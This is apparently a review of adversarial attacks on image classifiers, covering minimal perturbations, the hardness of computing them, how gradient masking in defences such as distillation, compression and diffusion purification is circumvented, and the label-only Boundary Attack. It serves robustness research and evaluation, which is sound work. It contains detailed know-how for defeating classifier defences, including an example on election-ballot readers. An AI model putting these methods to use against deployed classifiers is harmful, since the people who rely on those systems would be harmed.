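# Finding Near-Minimal Adversarial Perturbations When Gradients Mislead: Decision-Based and Architecture-Based Attacks

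## Minimal adversarial perturbations and what an attacker can observe

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a machine-learning model's input that makes the model change its answer. The best-known cases involve images. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) gives the example of VGG-19, an image-recognition network, which might correctly label a photograph "tiger cat" but label it "bus" after slight changes to the pixel values. A person often cannot tell the two pictures apart. Such attacks are older than modern neural networks. The US standards institute NIST (2025) traces early instances to work by Kearns and Li in 1988, followed by attacks on spam filters in 2004. According to NIST, two groups independently discovered in 2013 that gradient optimisation is an effective way to produce adversarial inputs.

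Researchers usually measure how fragile a classifier is by attacking it and recording the smallest change they found that made it misclassify an image. Most of this work uses three image datasets. MNIST holds 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. ImageNet, in its most common version, holds more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories.

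### The smallest change that flips the label

A classifier takes an image x, written as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and computes a number called a logit for each class. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For example, logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 become probabilities of roughly 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The label is the class with the largest logit, which also has the largest probability because softmax keeps the order. The label alone carries much less information than the logits or probabilities. If the second logit were 1.99 instead of 1.0, the label would be the same even though the top two classes would be almost tied.

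The minimal adversarial perturbation is the solution δ of this problem:

minimise ‖δ‖, subject to label(x + δ) ≠ label(x) and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every pixel i.

The second condition keeps the result a valid image. Some versions of the problem, such as the one in *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026), compare the new label with the true label instead of the original prediction. The difference matters only for images that the classifier already gets wrong, which then need no perturbation. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the classifier switches from one label to another, and the problem amounts to finding the nearest point just across it.

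"Nearest" depends on the norm, the rule for measuring the size of δ. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, a 2016 paper whose attack became a standard benchmark, lists three widely used norms. The L0 norm counts the pixels that changed, the L2 norm is the Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of squared changes), and the L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel. For example, brightening four pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.5 each is a change of 4 in L0, √(4 × 0.25) = 1 in L2 and 0.5 in L-infinity. Shifting all 784 pixels by 0.05 is a larger change in L0 (784) and L2 (1.4), but a ten times smaller one in L-infinity (0.05). The paper notes that no such distance matches human perception perfectly.

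Reported distances also depend on the units used. *Foolbox* (2017), a widely used library of attacks, divides pixel values by their allowed range, so that images stored on a scale of 0 to 255 give the same distances as those stored on a scale of 0 to 1. Brendel and colleagues report the squared L2 distance divided by the number of pixels. An MNIST score of 0.0036 on that scale corresponds to an L2 distance of about 1.7.

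The minimal perturbation can be computed exactly for a linear classifier that chooses between two labels by the sign of f(x) = w·x + b. Its decision boundary is the hyperplane where f is zero. A perturbation δ that moves x onto the boundary must satisfy w·δ = −f(x). Since |w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖‖δ‖, the L2 norm of δ must be at least |f(x)|/‖w‖. The perturbation −f(x)w/‖w‖², which is parallel to w, has exactly this norm, so it is minimal, and |f(x)|/‖w‖ is the L2 distance from x to the boundary.

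A two-pixel image x = (0.6, 0.8) with w = (3, 4) and b = −2 gives f(x) = 3 and ‖w‖ = 5. The L2 distance to the boundary is therefore 3/5 = 0.6, and the nearest boundary point is (0.24, 0.32). For L-infinity, by the same argument, the denominator is the sum of the absolute weights, 7, so lowering both pixels by about 0.43 reaches the boundary. For L0, changing one pixel is enough, but only the second will work. Lowering it by 0.75 reaches the boundary, whereas the first would have to fall by 1.0, to an impossible brightness of −0.4.

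The L-infinity formula also explains how changes too faint to notice can flip a label. With 784 weights of size 1 and f(x) = 10, shifting each pixel by 10/784, or about 0.013, in the direction that lowers f is enough to reach the boundary, because the small effects add up.

With more than two classes, the boundary between the current class and each rival is a flat surface of its own. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, compute the distance to each of these surfaces and take the smallest. (Points exactly on a boundary are ties, so in practice they lengthen the final perturbation by 2 per cent to land on the far side.)

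### Why deep networks have no such formula

The formula works because a single w describes the classifier everywhere, whereas a deep network's effective weights change with the input. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore approximate the network with a linear classifier at the current point, step to that classifier's boundary, and repeat until the label changes. They acknowledge that this procedure is greedy and is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation.

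The difficulty is easiest to see in ReLU networks. Each neuron takes an incoming sum z and outputs max(0, z), so it is either active and passes z on, or inactive and outputs zero. Once the pattern of active and inactive neurons is fixed, the whole network is an affine function. The inputs that share a pattern form a polytope, a region with flat sides. *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks* (Croce and Hein, 2018) points out that finding the smallest adversarial perturbation within one region is an easy optimisation problem. However, the number of regions grows exponentially with the size of the network. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) observes that a naive search over n ReLUs can split into 2ⁿ cases.

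Katz and colleagues argued that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no one expects an algorithm that is fast on every instance. Their proof had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange (2021) repaired in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*.

The argument encodes a logic problem, 3SAT, as a network. 3SAT asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause in a formula, where a clause looks like "A or not B or C". It is NP-complete. The network has one input per variable. For each clause, a few ReLUs output 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it does not, and a last neuron adds these outputs. Because inputs are real numbers, the network must also rule out values between 0 (false) and 1 (true). Sälzer and Lange do this with a pair of ReLUs that compute |x − ½| − ½, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. The formula has a solution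 exactly when some input makes all these checks zero and the sum equal to the number of clauses. A method that could always decide quickly whether such an input exists could therefore solve 3SAT quickly.

The same obstacle applies to attacks. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) shows that finding the worst perturbation inside a box around an input is NP-hard for ReLU networks. Even approximation is hard. According to *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018), unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee to approximate the smallest L1 perturbation (measured by the sum of absolute changes) within a factor of about ln n for a network of n neurons. For 10,000 neurons, that factor is about 9.

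Restricting the network's size makes the problem tractable only in some cases. Sälzer and Lange show that it can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed bound, but that it is already hard with a single layer. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that it is also hard for networks with one input and a width of four neurons, if their depth is unbounded.

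All of this concerns the worst network someone could construct, and trained networks may be far easier to verify. Katz and colleagues proved several properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, and found that their exact solver could ignore many of the ReLUs during solving. However, *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) still describes networks beyond a few million neurons as a challenge.

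### Bounds from above and below

The exact minimum is usually too hard to compute, so researchers bound it from above and below. A successful attack finds a misclassified input, and the distance to that input is an upper bound on the minimum. A certificate proves that no input within some radius changes the label, which makes that radius a lower bound. *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (2026) defines verification as certifying that the distance from a test point to the decision boundary is at least some ε.

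The proven lower bound on the minimal perturbation can be far below the smallest perturbation that attacks find. In *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) built a digit classifier called ABS ("analysis by synthesis"). It fits a generative model of each digit to the image and picks the digit whose model fits best. They proved a lower bound on the L2 perturbation that averages 0.69 over the test set, while the smallest perturbations their attacks found had a median of 2.3. Comparing a mean with a median is imprecise, but these results clearly leave a wide range of possible values for the minimal perturbation.

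An attack that fails gives no bound, because the input may be robust or the search may have been poor. Schott and colleagues therefore ran many attacks on each image and kept the smallest successful perturbation. Adding another attack can tighten this upper bound but never loosen it.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a label the attacker chose in advance. In *HopSkipJumpAttack*, Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) express both goals with one function, S, which is positive when the attack has succeeded. For an untargeted attack, S is the highest probability among the other classes minus the probability of the original class; for a targeted attack, it is the probability of the chosen class minus the highest probability among the rest. The minimum untargeted distance is the smallest of the minimum targeted distances, so requiring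 a particular label never shortens it. Targeted runs can therefore help find the untargeted minimum. Scionis and colleagues target each of the nine most likely wrong classes and accept any misclassification that results.

### Two ways to score a model

A test set yields one distance per image, and these distances are commonly summarized in two ways. The first is the median distance, which is the median size of the smallest perturbations found. Schott and colleagues count an image that the model already misclassifies as distance zero and an image on which every attack fails as infinite, so the median is the perturbation size at which accuracy falls to 50 per cent. The second is robust accuracy, which is the share of images that the model still classifies correctly when perturbations up to a fixed size ε are allowed. Both measures overestimate the model's robustness if the attacks are weak.

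Robust accuracy at a fixed threshold and median distance can also rank two models differently. Schott and colleagues compared Binary ABS, a version of their own model that first rounds each pixel to black or white, with the Madry MNIST network, a digit classifier that Madry and colleagues had trained against L-infinity perturbations of size 0.3. At ε = 0.3, the threshold used in its training, the Madry network had the higher robust accuracy, 88 per cent against 77. However, its median distance was smaller, 0.34 against 0.44, so raising the threshold to 0.35 reverses the ranking, with the Madry network below 50 per cent and Binary ABS still above it.

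The median also hides differences at small perturbations. More images broke below 0.3 on Binary ABS than on the Madry network, so someone who cares about small perturbations has reason to prefer the Madry network. The full curve of robust accuracy against ε shows both the median and these early failures. Scionis and colleagues drew such curves for 30 published defences and found that the rankings of newer models also change with ε. Under L2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places, and under L-infinity, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two. Some of that movement is unsurprising, since an ε near zero ranks models by ordinary accuracy. Beyond the customary L-infinity threshold, they saw only one pair of models change places.

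They also suggest rejecting a new model if an attack that takes little compute already pushes its curve below an established model's, since further attacks can only lower the new model's curve. This shortcut can mislead because the established model's curve is also an upper bound, and a better attack might lower it below the new model's.

### What the attacker knows and what the attack uses

Brendel and colleagues classify attacks by the information that guides their search, and the table extends their scheme to attacks that use a model's known structure.

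| Type of attack | What guides the search | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | Derivatives of the model's loss or scores with respect to the pixels | The model's structure and weights |
| Score-based | Probabilities or logits | Queries that return scores |
| Decision-based | The predicted label | Queries that return a label, and one input that already has a wrong label |
| Transfer-based | Gradients of a surrogate model | A surrogate, and usually data to train it |
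| Architecture-based | The geometry that follows from the model's structure | The model's structure and weights |

A query is one input submitted and one answer received. An attacker who receives scores can estimate a gradient by slightly changing one pixel value at a time and recording how the probabilities change. This takes at least 784 queries per gradient on MNIST and about 150,000 for an ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours. If the attacker receives only labels, these small changes are useless for almost all images, because the label changes only at the decision boundary. The main decision-based attacks therefore start from an image that the model already mislabels, however different from the original, and search near the boundary for a smaller perturbation.

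A surrogate is a model that the attacker owns. The attacker computes a perturbation on the surrogate and tries the result on the target, because adversarial examples often carry over between models. Researchers disagree on how to classify this attack. Chen and colleagues count it as decision-based, since the target need only return labels, while Brendel and colleagues keep it separate because it requires information about the training data.

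A second set of terms describes the attacker's knowledge. NIST defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, and a black-box attacker as one who can submit queries but otherwise has little or no knowledge of it. Grey-box covers everything between. A white-box attack need not be gradient-based, although much of the literature treats the terms as equivalent. Croce and Hein's attack, for example, needs every weight of the network, but it uses them to write down linear regions and solve for the nearest misclassified point inside them, without following the gradient of the loss. A developer with full access to a model can also run a decision-based attack on it and ignore the weights.

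An attacker with white-box access can also run every black-box attack, so the extra access cannot weaken the best available attack. The attacker can still get a worse result by choosing a gradient-based search when the gradients are uninformative. The attacks that Scionis and colleagues collected have this limitation because they are all white-box and gradient-based. The researchers warn that their method does not faithfully evaluate defences that obscure gradients or contain non-differentiable parts.

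## How gradient masking hides small perturbations

Most gradient-based attacks build a perturbation in many small steps. The standard one is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It uses a loss L that grows as the probability of the true label falls, usually the cross-entropy, which is −log p for a true label with probability p. Starting from a random point within ε of the original image, PGD repeats

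xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇L(xₖ))).

Here ∇L contains the derivative of the loss with respect to each pixel, α is the step size, and clip pulls back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value. Because PGD uses only the signs of the derivatives, a derivative of 10⁻¹⁶ moves a pixel as far as a derivative of 10. PGD fails when the derivatives are exactly zero, or when their signs are wrong for a step of size α. A model masks its gradients if it causes either failure even though small adversarial perturbations exist.

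In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) described three types of gradient masking that defences cause. Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect because the model contains a non-differentiable operation or is numerically unstable. Stochastic gradients change from run to run because the defence is random. Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long chains of computation. They circumvented seven of the nine ICLR 2018 defences they examined.

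### Saturated outputs

Defensive distillation, which Papernot and colleagues proposed in 2016, masks gradients through the softmax. The method divides every logit by a temperature T before exponentiating. A teacher network trains at a high T, then a second network with the same architecture trains at the same T to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. At test time the defender sets T back to 1.

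Suppose T is 100 and there are two classes. For the second network to give the true class a probability of 0.993 during training, the divided logits must differ by 5, so the logits themselves must differ by 500. At T = 1 the logits still differ by 500, and the other class gets a probability of e⁻⁵⁰⁰, or about 7 × 10⁻²¹⁸. A 32-bit float can't hold a positive number smaller than about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores zero.

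The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the logits is p − y, where p is the vector of probabilities and y has a 1 for the true class and a 0 elsewhere. Both vectors are now (1, 0), so their difference is (0, 0). Backpropagation computes the pixel derivatives by multiplying this difference by the derivatives of each layer, from last to first, so they are all zero too.

According to Brendel and colleagues, distillation cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from nearly 100 per cent to 0.5 per cent, and Carlini and Wagner restored it to almost 100 per cent by attacking the logits. The difference between the other class's logit and the true class's logit cannot saturate, because its derivatives with respect to those logits are 1 and −1 however large the difference is. Lowering the temperature doesn't move the decision boundary, because equal logits stay equal at every temperature.

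Saturation can also happen without a defence. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, trained six kinds of classifier to decide whether a bubble on a US election ballot is blank or marked. They ran 20 steps of PGD on 500 marked and 500 blank bubbles and checked whether the largest derivative was exactly zero. For a ResNet-20, a common image network, it was zero at the first step on all 1,000 images. For a small three-layer network it was zero on all the marked bubbles and none of the blank ones, and for a linear classifier it was never zero. These results are for models trained only on clearly blank or filled bubbles.

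The zero gradients came from the softmax. One image produced logits of 49.2 and −48.6, which make the probability of the wrong class about 3 × 10⁻⁴³. Floats lose precision below about 10⁻³⁸, so the calculation returned zero. A similar-looking image with logits of 18.5 and −18.1 gave a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶ and a usable gradient.

They then attacked the models with a version of PGD that adapts its step size, using either the cross-entropy or the difference between the two logits as the loss. The table gives the ResNet-20's robust accuracy, in per cent, for two training sets, one of which included hundreds of thousands of additional ambiguous marks.

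| Training set | Loss | ε = 4/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With ambiguous marks | Cross-entropy | 16.8 | 64.7 | 64.5 | 64.4 |
| With ambiguous marks | Logit difference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clear marks only | Cross-entropy | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Clear marks only | Logit difference | 100 | 99.5 | 50.0 | 0 |

An ε of 255/255 lets the attacker turn a bubble into any other image, so a working attack must bring accuracy to zero. The cross-entropy attack left accuracy at 64 per cent on one model and 100 per cent on the other. On the model trained with ambiguous marks, it also did worse as ε grew from 4/255 to 16/255, even though the larger ε allows every perturbation the smaller one does. The masking did not matter equally in every case, since neither loss found an adversarial perturbation of 8/255 or less on the model trained with clear marks only.

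### Non-differentiable steps

If a model rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth, 0.42 and 0.421 both become 0.4. The derivative there is zero, but raising the pixel to 0.46 changes the rounded value to 0.5. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) describes the same effect in heavily quantised networks, which round their internal numbers to save memory and computation.

The usual fix is what Athalye and colleagues call backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real model but, when computing the gradient, replaces the step that masks it with something differentiable. The simplest replacement is the identity function, which treats the step's derivative as 1 (the straight-through estimate). A more elaborate one is a neural network trained to imitate the step.

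In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tried both on defences that compress and decompress an image before classifying it, in the hope of removing any perturbation. The table shows the percentage accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs under PGD with ε = 4/255. Hyperprior and CRDR are neural compressors. CRDR has a setting that makes its output look more like natural photographs, and it is set high here.

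| Gradient that PGD follows | Hyperprior | CRDR, high realism |
|---|---|---|
| None (no attack) | 78.73 | 61.72 |
| Classifier only, ignoring the compressor | 48.76 | 59.80 |
| True gradient through the compressor | 78.84 | 35.88 |
| Straight-through estimate | 10.94 | 56.36 |
| Network imitating the compressor | 0.98 | 47.62 |

The Hyperprior compressor's true gradient was useless for attacking the model. Even 400 steps of PGD left accuracy at about 79 per cent, as did an attack that replaced the compressor's gradient with random noise. When an imitation network supplied the gradient, accuracy fell below 1 per cent.

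For CRDR, the true gradient gave the strongest attack in the table. Räber and colleagues conclude that realistic compression makes a classifier harder to attack for reasons other than gradient masking. Their evidence partly supports this, since increasing realism raised robust accuracy without making the loss surface more jagged. However, raising the number of PGD steps from 10 to 400 cut the accuracy of the high-realism version from 36 to 19 per cent, so the figure in the table is far from the true minimum. At ε = 16/255, the imitation network beat the true gradient, reducing accuracy to 8 per cent rather than 14, which suggests some masking at that size. All of their attacks used PGD, and a gradient-free search might do better.

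### Randomness

Some defences add noise to the image or switch off random neurons each time they run, so each gradient comes from a different random version of the model. The standard solution is expectation over transformation, which averages the gradient over many runs. Averaging 100 independent runs reduces the noise in the gradient by a factor of ten but takes 100 times as much computation.

That much computation can be prohibitive for diffusion purification, a defence in which a generative model adds noise to an image and then removes it over several steps. Räber and colleagues attacked a reduced, nine-step version, using 64 images that it classified correctly and an ε of 8/255. After 50 steps of PGD with averaging, accuracy fluctuated around 28 per cent, but only 14 per cent of the images kept the right label at all 100 steps. These figures differ because the same image can get different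 labels on different runs. The decision boundary is therefore not a fixed surface, and an evaluator has to decide how many misclassifications count as a successful attack. The experiment ran for two days on two high-end GPUs, a rate of 16 images per GPU per day.

Some gradients of this kind are wrong. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness research, reports that Kassis and colleagues found errors in how diffusion purification pipelines computed their gradients, and that their tool, DiffBreak, differentiates through the process correctly. Averaging would not have corrected these errors, because they were systematic.

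### Plateaus and ripples

A correct gradient can still be useless because it describes only the immediate surroundings of a point. Brendel and colleagues note that many robust training methods produce a plateau with sharp edges around each data point. Suppose the probability of the true label stays at 0.99 until a pixel has changed by 0.10, then drops to zero by 0.11. The minimal perturbation lies between those two values, but the derivative is zero at the original image and everywhere else on the plateau. The three types of obfuscated gradients that Athalye and colleagues describe do not cover this case well, since the gradient is computed correctly.

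Training can also cause masking by accident. TRADES is a widely used method that trains a network on adversarial examples. According to Li and colleagues, whose work *Auto-ART* cites, particular TRADES training settings cause masking, which makes the network seem more robust than it is.

Ripples cause the opposite problem. The function f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x) rises by about 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, with ripples only 0.01 high. But its slope, 1 + 10 cos(1000x), swings between −9 and 11 and is negative at almost half of all points, so an attacker who follows the sign of the slope will often go the wrong way. Comparing f at two points 0.1 apart gives an estimated slope between 0.8 and 1.2, which always has the right sign.

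Kernel machines seem to have this problem. These models, tested by Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, classify an input by its similarity to the training examples, which they measure with a function called a kernel. Comparing an input with every training example is slow, so some models approximate the kernel with thousands of random waves. For the Laplace kernel, the wave frequencies come from a Cauchy distribution, which occasionally produces enormous values. A wave's slope is proportional to its frequency, so a few very high-frequency waves can dominate the gradient while contributing little to the overall trend of the model's output.

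One test for masking compared PGD with SPSA, a score-based attack that shifts all pixels at once in random directions and estimates the gradient from the change in the loss. The test used a Laplacian model with 50,000 random features, which had 89 per cent accuracy on unperturbed images from KMNIST, a dataset of handwritten Japanese characters. At ε = 8/255, accuracy was 85 per cent under PGD and 30 per cent under SPSA. At ε = 20/255, it was 81 per cent under PGD and 9 per cent under SPSA.

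For a similar model with a Gaussian kernel, tested on clothing images, PGD was the stronger attack at 8/255, leaving 43 per cent accuracy against 49 per cent for the other attack. Yadav and colleagues explain that Gaussian models also draw some high frequencies, but that PGD recovers from them over several steps. They found no masking in the models that used the Laplace kernel directly, so the masking comes from the random approximation. It does not undermine their broader finding that kernel machines tend to lose accuracy more slowly than ordinary neural networks as perturbations grow.

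### Inference by inner optimisation

Some classifiers compute their answer iteratively, such as by feeding a network's output back into it or searching for the best fit to the image. The ABS digit classifier, which fits a generative model of each digit, is one example. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that such a loop, written out in full, is equivalent to an extremely deep network. If each of 200 repetitions halves the gradient, it shrinks to about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹ of its original size, which a 32-bit float stores as zero. If each doubles it, the gradient grows by a factor of about 10⁶⁰ and overflows.

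Repeated JPEG compression is a clear example. Earlier work suggested that compressing and decompressing an image many times strengthens the defence. Räber and colleagues tested this with a smooth version of JPEG that lets gradients pass through. They separately varied the number of rounds in the defence and the number through which the attacker computed the gradient. They used ε = 8/255 in all of these tests.

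| Rounds in the defence | Rounds in the attacker's gradient | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 69.92 | 67.92 |
| 50 | 5 | 69.92 | 43.56 |
| 50 | 1 | 69.92 | 7.10 |
| 1 | 1 | 71.54 | 5.50 |
| 0 | 25 | 80.64 | 78.94 |

Fifty rounds of compression appeared to stop the attack almost completely, but against a gradient computed through a single round, they improved on one round of compression by less than two percentage points. The earlier attack had failed because its perturbations were poor. In the last row, perturbations computed through 25 rounds barely harmed a classifier with no compression, so almost any model would have looked robust against them.

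### What the repairs require

To repair a gradient, an attacker has to know why it failed. Switching from the cross-entropy to the logits requires access to the logits and fixes only problems at the output layer. It would not help with the saturated sigmoid network that Brendel and colleagues describe, in which training pushes internal neurons onto the flat parts of their response curves.

To use the straight-through estimate, the attacker must know which step blocks the gradient and be able to run it. The estimate also assumes that the step's output is close to its input, which is reasonable for rounding or light compression. An imitation network does not need this assumption, and the attacker can train it on examples of the step's inputs and outputs without knowing how the step works. However, it needs many examples and may fail when the step is random. When Räber and colleagues tried one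 against diffusion purification, accuracy on 100 images was 69 per cent under attack and 68 per cent without. They suspect that the network could not reproduce the wide variation in the diffusion model's output.

Averaging requires the attacker to control the random draws, or at least to be able to run the defence repeatedly. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* also lists averaging as a way around quantisation. Averaging alone should not be enough there, because the average of many zero gradients is still zero, so the attacker would also need a substitute gradient. Shortening an inner loop, as in the JPEG experiment, requires knowing how the loop works.

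The wrong repair can make a model look robust again. The straight-through estimate cut Hyperprior to 11 per cent but left CRDR at 56 per cent, whereas CRDR's own gradient would have cut it to 36. *Auto-ART* concludes that no single procedure yet handles masking across deterministic, random, multimodal and agentic systems.

Evaluators can test whether their attack is strong enough by planting an adversarial example and checking whether the attack finds it. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues proposed this test in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022). For each test image, they keep all of the network except its last layer and train a new last layer to separate slightly perturbed copies of the image from copies at the full distance ε. If the new layer separates them perfectly, adversarial examples exist by construction. They also rescale the new layer so that its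 logits have the same range as the original ones, because very large logits alone can defeat a weak attack.

The original evaluations of 11 of 13 published defences failed this test. Stronger attacks had already broken nine of those defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a planted example may be easier to find than a natural one, so Zimmermann and colleagues also record how often random guessing succeeds.

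### What scores and labels still reveal

A score-based attacker estimates the gradient from the model's output scores instead of computing it directly, but some causes of gradient masking also make this estimate fail. If a distilled network returns probabilities of exactly 1 and 0, small changes to the image leave them unchanged, so the estimated gradient is zero. The attacker could avoid this problem by using logits, but few deployed systems return them. A plateau in the scores also produces an estimate of zero unless the attacker's test changes are large enough to reach its edge.

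Randomness also disrupts slope estimates, because dividing a small difference in scores by a small distance magnifies the noise. If each score carries random noise of about 0.01 and the attacker compares two images that differ by 0.002 in one pixel, the estimated slope has an error of about 7. If the true slope is 1, the attacker must average around 50 pairs of queries per pixel to reduce the error to the size of the slope.

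Score-based estimates work better against rounding and ripples, as SPSA did on the Laplacian models, because the attacker can compare points far enough apart to span the rounding steps or average out the ripples. They use only the final scores, so they also avoid differentiating through an inner loop.

An attacker who sees only labels can still locate the boundary by starting on the far side of it. The attacker draws a straight line from the original image to any image that the model labels differently, and queries the midpoint. If the midpoint has the original label, the label must change somewhere in the farther half of the line, and otherwise somewhere in the nearer half. Repeating this on the half that contains the change locates it to within a millionth of the line's length after 20 queries. Saturated probabilities do not prevent this, because the largest logit still determines the label,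 and Brendel and colleagues confirmed that distilled networks remain vulnerable to a label-only attack. A plateau does not prevent it either, because the attacker approaches the plateau's edge from outside.

Random defences still cause trouble because the model may give a wrong label by chance near the boundary, so the attacker has to repeat queries to be sure of an answer. A line from the original image towards an arbitrary image also usually crosses the boundary much farther away than the nearest boundary point, so the attacker has to search along the boundary for a closer one.

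## The Boundary Attack: a random walk that uses only labels

The Boundary Attack starts from an image that the model mislabels and walks towards the original image, staying on the mislabelled side of the decision boundary. When Brendel and colleagues introduced it in 2017, label-only attacks on deep networks relied on surrogate models or simple noise.

### One step of the walk

An untargeted attack starts from random pixel values, redrawn until the model labels them differently from the original image. A targeted attack can start from any image that the model puts in the target class. The reference implementation, documented in Foolbox's *Decision-based attacks*, starts the untargeted walk closer to the original by blending the original with noise until the label changes.

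Call the original image x, the current adversarial image a, and the L2 distance between them d. The attacker builds each proposal in three steps:

1. Draw Gaussian noise for every pixel, remove the part that points towards or away from x, and rescale the rest to length δd. Add this sideways step, s, to a.
2. The sideways step has increased the distance from x to d√(1 + δ²). Pull the point straight back to distance d, so that it lies on the sphere around x that passes through a.
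3. Move the point towards x by a fraction ε of the distance, and clip any pixel that has left the valid range.

Apart from the clipping, the proposal is

x + (1 − ε)(a − x + s)/√(1 + δ²).

The attacker then submits the proposal to the model. If the label is still wrong, the proposal replaces a. Otherwise the attacker discards it and draws new noise. With d = 10, δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the sideways step has length 1 and increases the distance to 10.05, the projection restores it to 10, and the inward step reduces it to 9.9. Every accepted image is adversarial, so the attacker can stop at any time and keep the latest one.

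The separate inward step is necessary because random noise alone almost never brings a high-dimensional point closer to x. Dong, Su and colleagues (2019) proved in *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* that the probability of getting closer with noise of a fixed scale falls at least as fast as 1/n², where n is the number of pixel values. A random direction is nearly perpendicular to the direction of x, so most of the step is sideways, which increases the distance. For a colour image of 112 by 112 pixels, a random step of length 0.1d gets closer only if its inward part is almost ten times as large as usual.

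### How the step sizes adapt

The attacker adjusts δ by checking how often the sideways step alone leaves the image adversarial. If the boundary is nearly flat on the scale of the step, about half of the random directions keep it adversarial. A success rate far below 50 per cent suggests that the boundary bends within a single step, so the attacker reduces δ. If the rate is close to 50 per cent or higher, the attacker can increase δ.

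The inward step has its own success rate. The attacker reduces ε when too few inward steps succeed and increases it when too many do. The walk has converged when ε approaches zero, because even a tiny inward step then crosses the boundary.

In Foolbox, both step sizes start at 0.01 and change by a factor of 1.5. ARES, another attack library, has code to double the step sizes when more than half of recent trials succeed and halve them when fewer than a fifth do. The published code never records these outcomes, though, so the step sizes never change. An evaluator who used it would run a weaker attack than the one in the original paper.

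Later researchers simplified the rule. Fu, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Decision-based Adversarial Attacks*, report that a well-chosen fixed δ performs almost as well as an adaptive one, so only ε needs to adapt. Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018), in *Guessing Smart*, found the success rates too noisy to be useful in runs of fewer than 15,000 queries. They shrank both steps after each consecutive failure and restored them after a success. This worked well early on, but after about 10,000 queries the restored steps were usually too large and wasted queries.

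### Why rejections dominate the cost

If every accepted proposal cuts the distance by 1 per cent, a walk that starts at distance 10 is at 10 × 0.99ᵏ after k acceptances. It reaches distance 1 when k = ln 10 / −ln 0.99, or about 230. The walk needs many more queries than this because most proposals fail as it gets closer to the original.

A flat boundary shows why. Suppose its nearest point is at distance h from x, and a lies on it at distance d. One sideways direction leads away from the boundary fastest. A proposal stays adversarial only if its random sideways direction, scaled to length 1, has a component along that best direction of at least about

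(ε/δ + δ/2) · h/√(d² − h²).

In an image with n pixel values, the typical size of this component is 1/√n, which is 0.036 for MNIST. With h = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the required component at d = 10 is 0.0075, and about 42 per cent of proposals succeed. At d = 1 the required component is 0.087, and fewer than 1 per cent succeed, so reducing d by another 1 per cent takes over 100 queries on average.

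Photographs are harder because they have more pixels. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the typical component is 0.0026, and steps of this size would essentially never succeed at d = 1, so the attacker has to take smaller ones. If each accepted step cuts the distance by only 0.01 per cent, going from 10 to 1 takes about 23,000 accepted steps instead of 230, plus the rejected ones.

### Comparison with gradient-based attacks

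Brendel and colleagues compared the Boundary Attack with three gradient-based attacks. FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, computes one gradient and looks for the shortest step along it that changes the label. DeepFool relies on repeated linear approximations. The Carlini–Wagner attack uses a gradient-based optimiser with several starting points to search for a small perturbation.

They used 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 250 from ImageNet. The table gives the median squared L2 distance divided by the number of pixel values, in the unit shown in each heading.

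| Attack | MNIST (10⁻³) | CIFAR-10 (10⁻⁶) | VGG-19 (10⁻⁷) | ResNet-50 (10⁻⁷) | Inception-v3 (10⁻⁷) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 42 | 25 | 10 | 10 | 9.7 |
| DeepFool | 4.3 | 5.8 | 1.9 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 2.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 | 2.2 | 0.76 |
| Boundary Attack | 3.6 | 5.6 | 2.9 | 1.0 | 0.65 |

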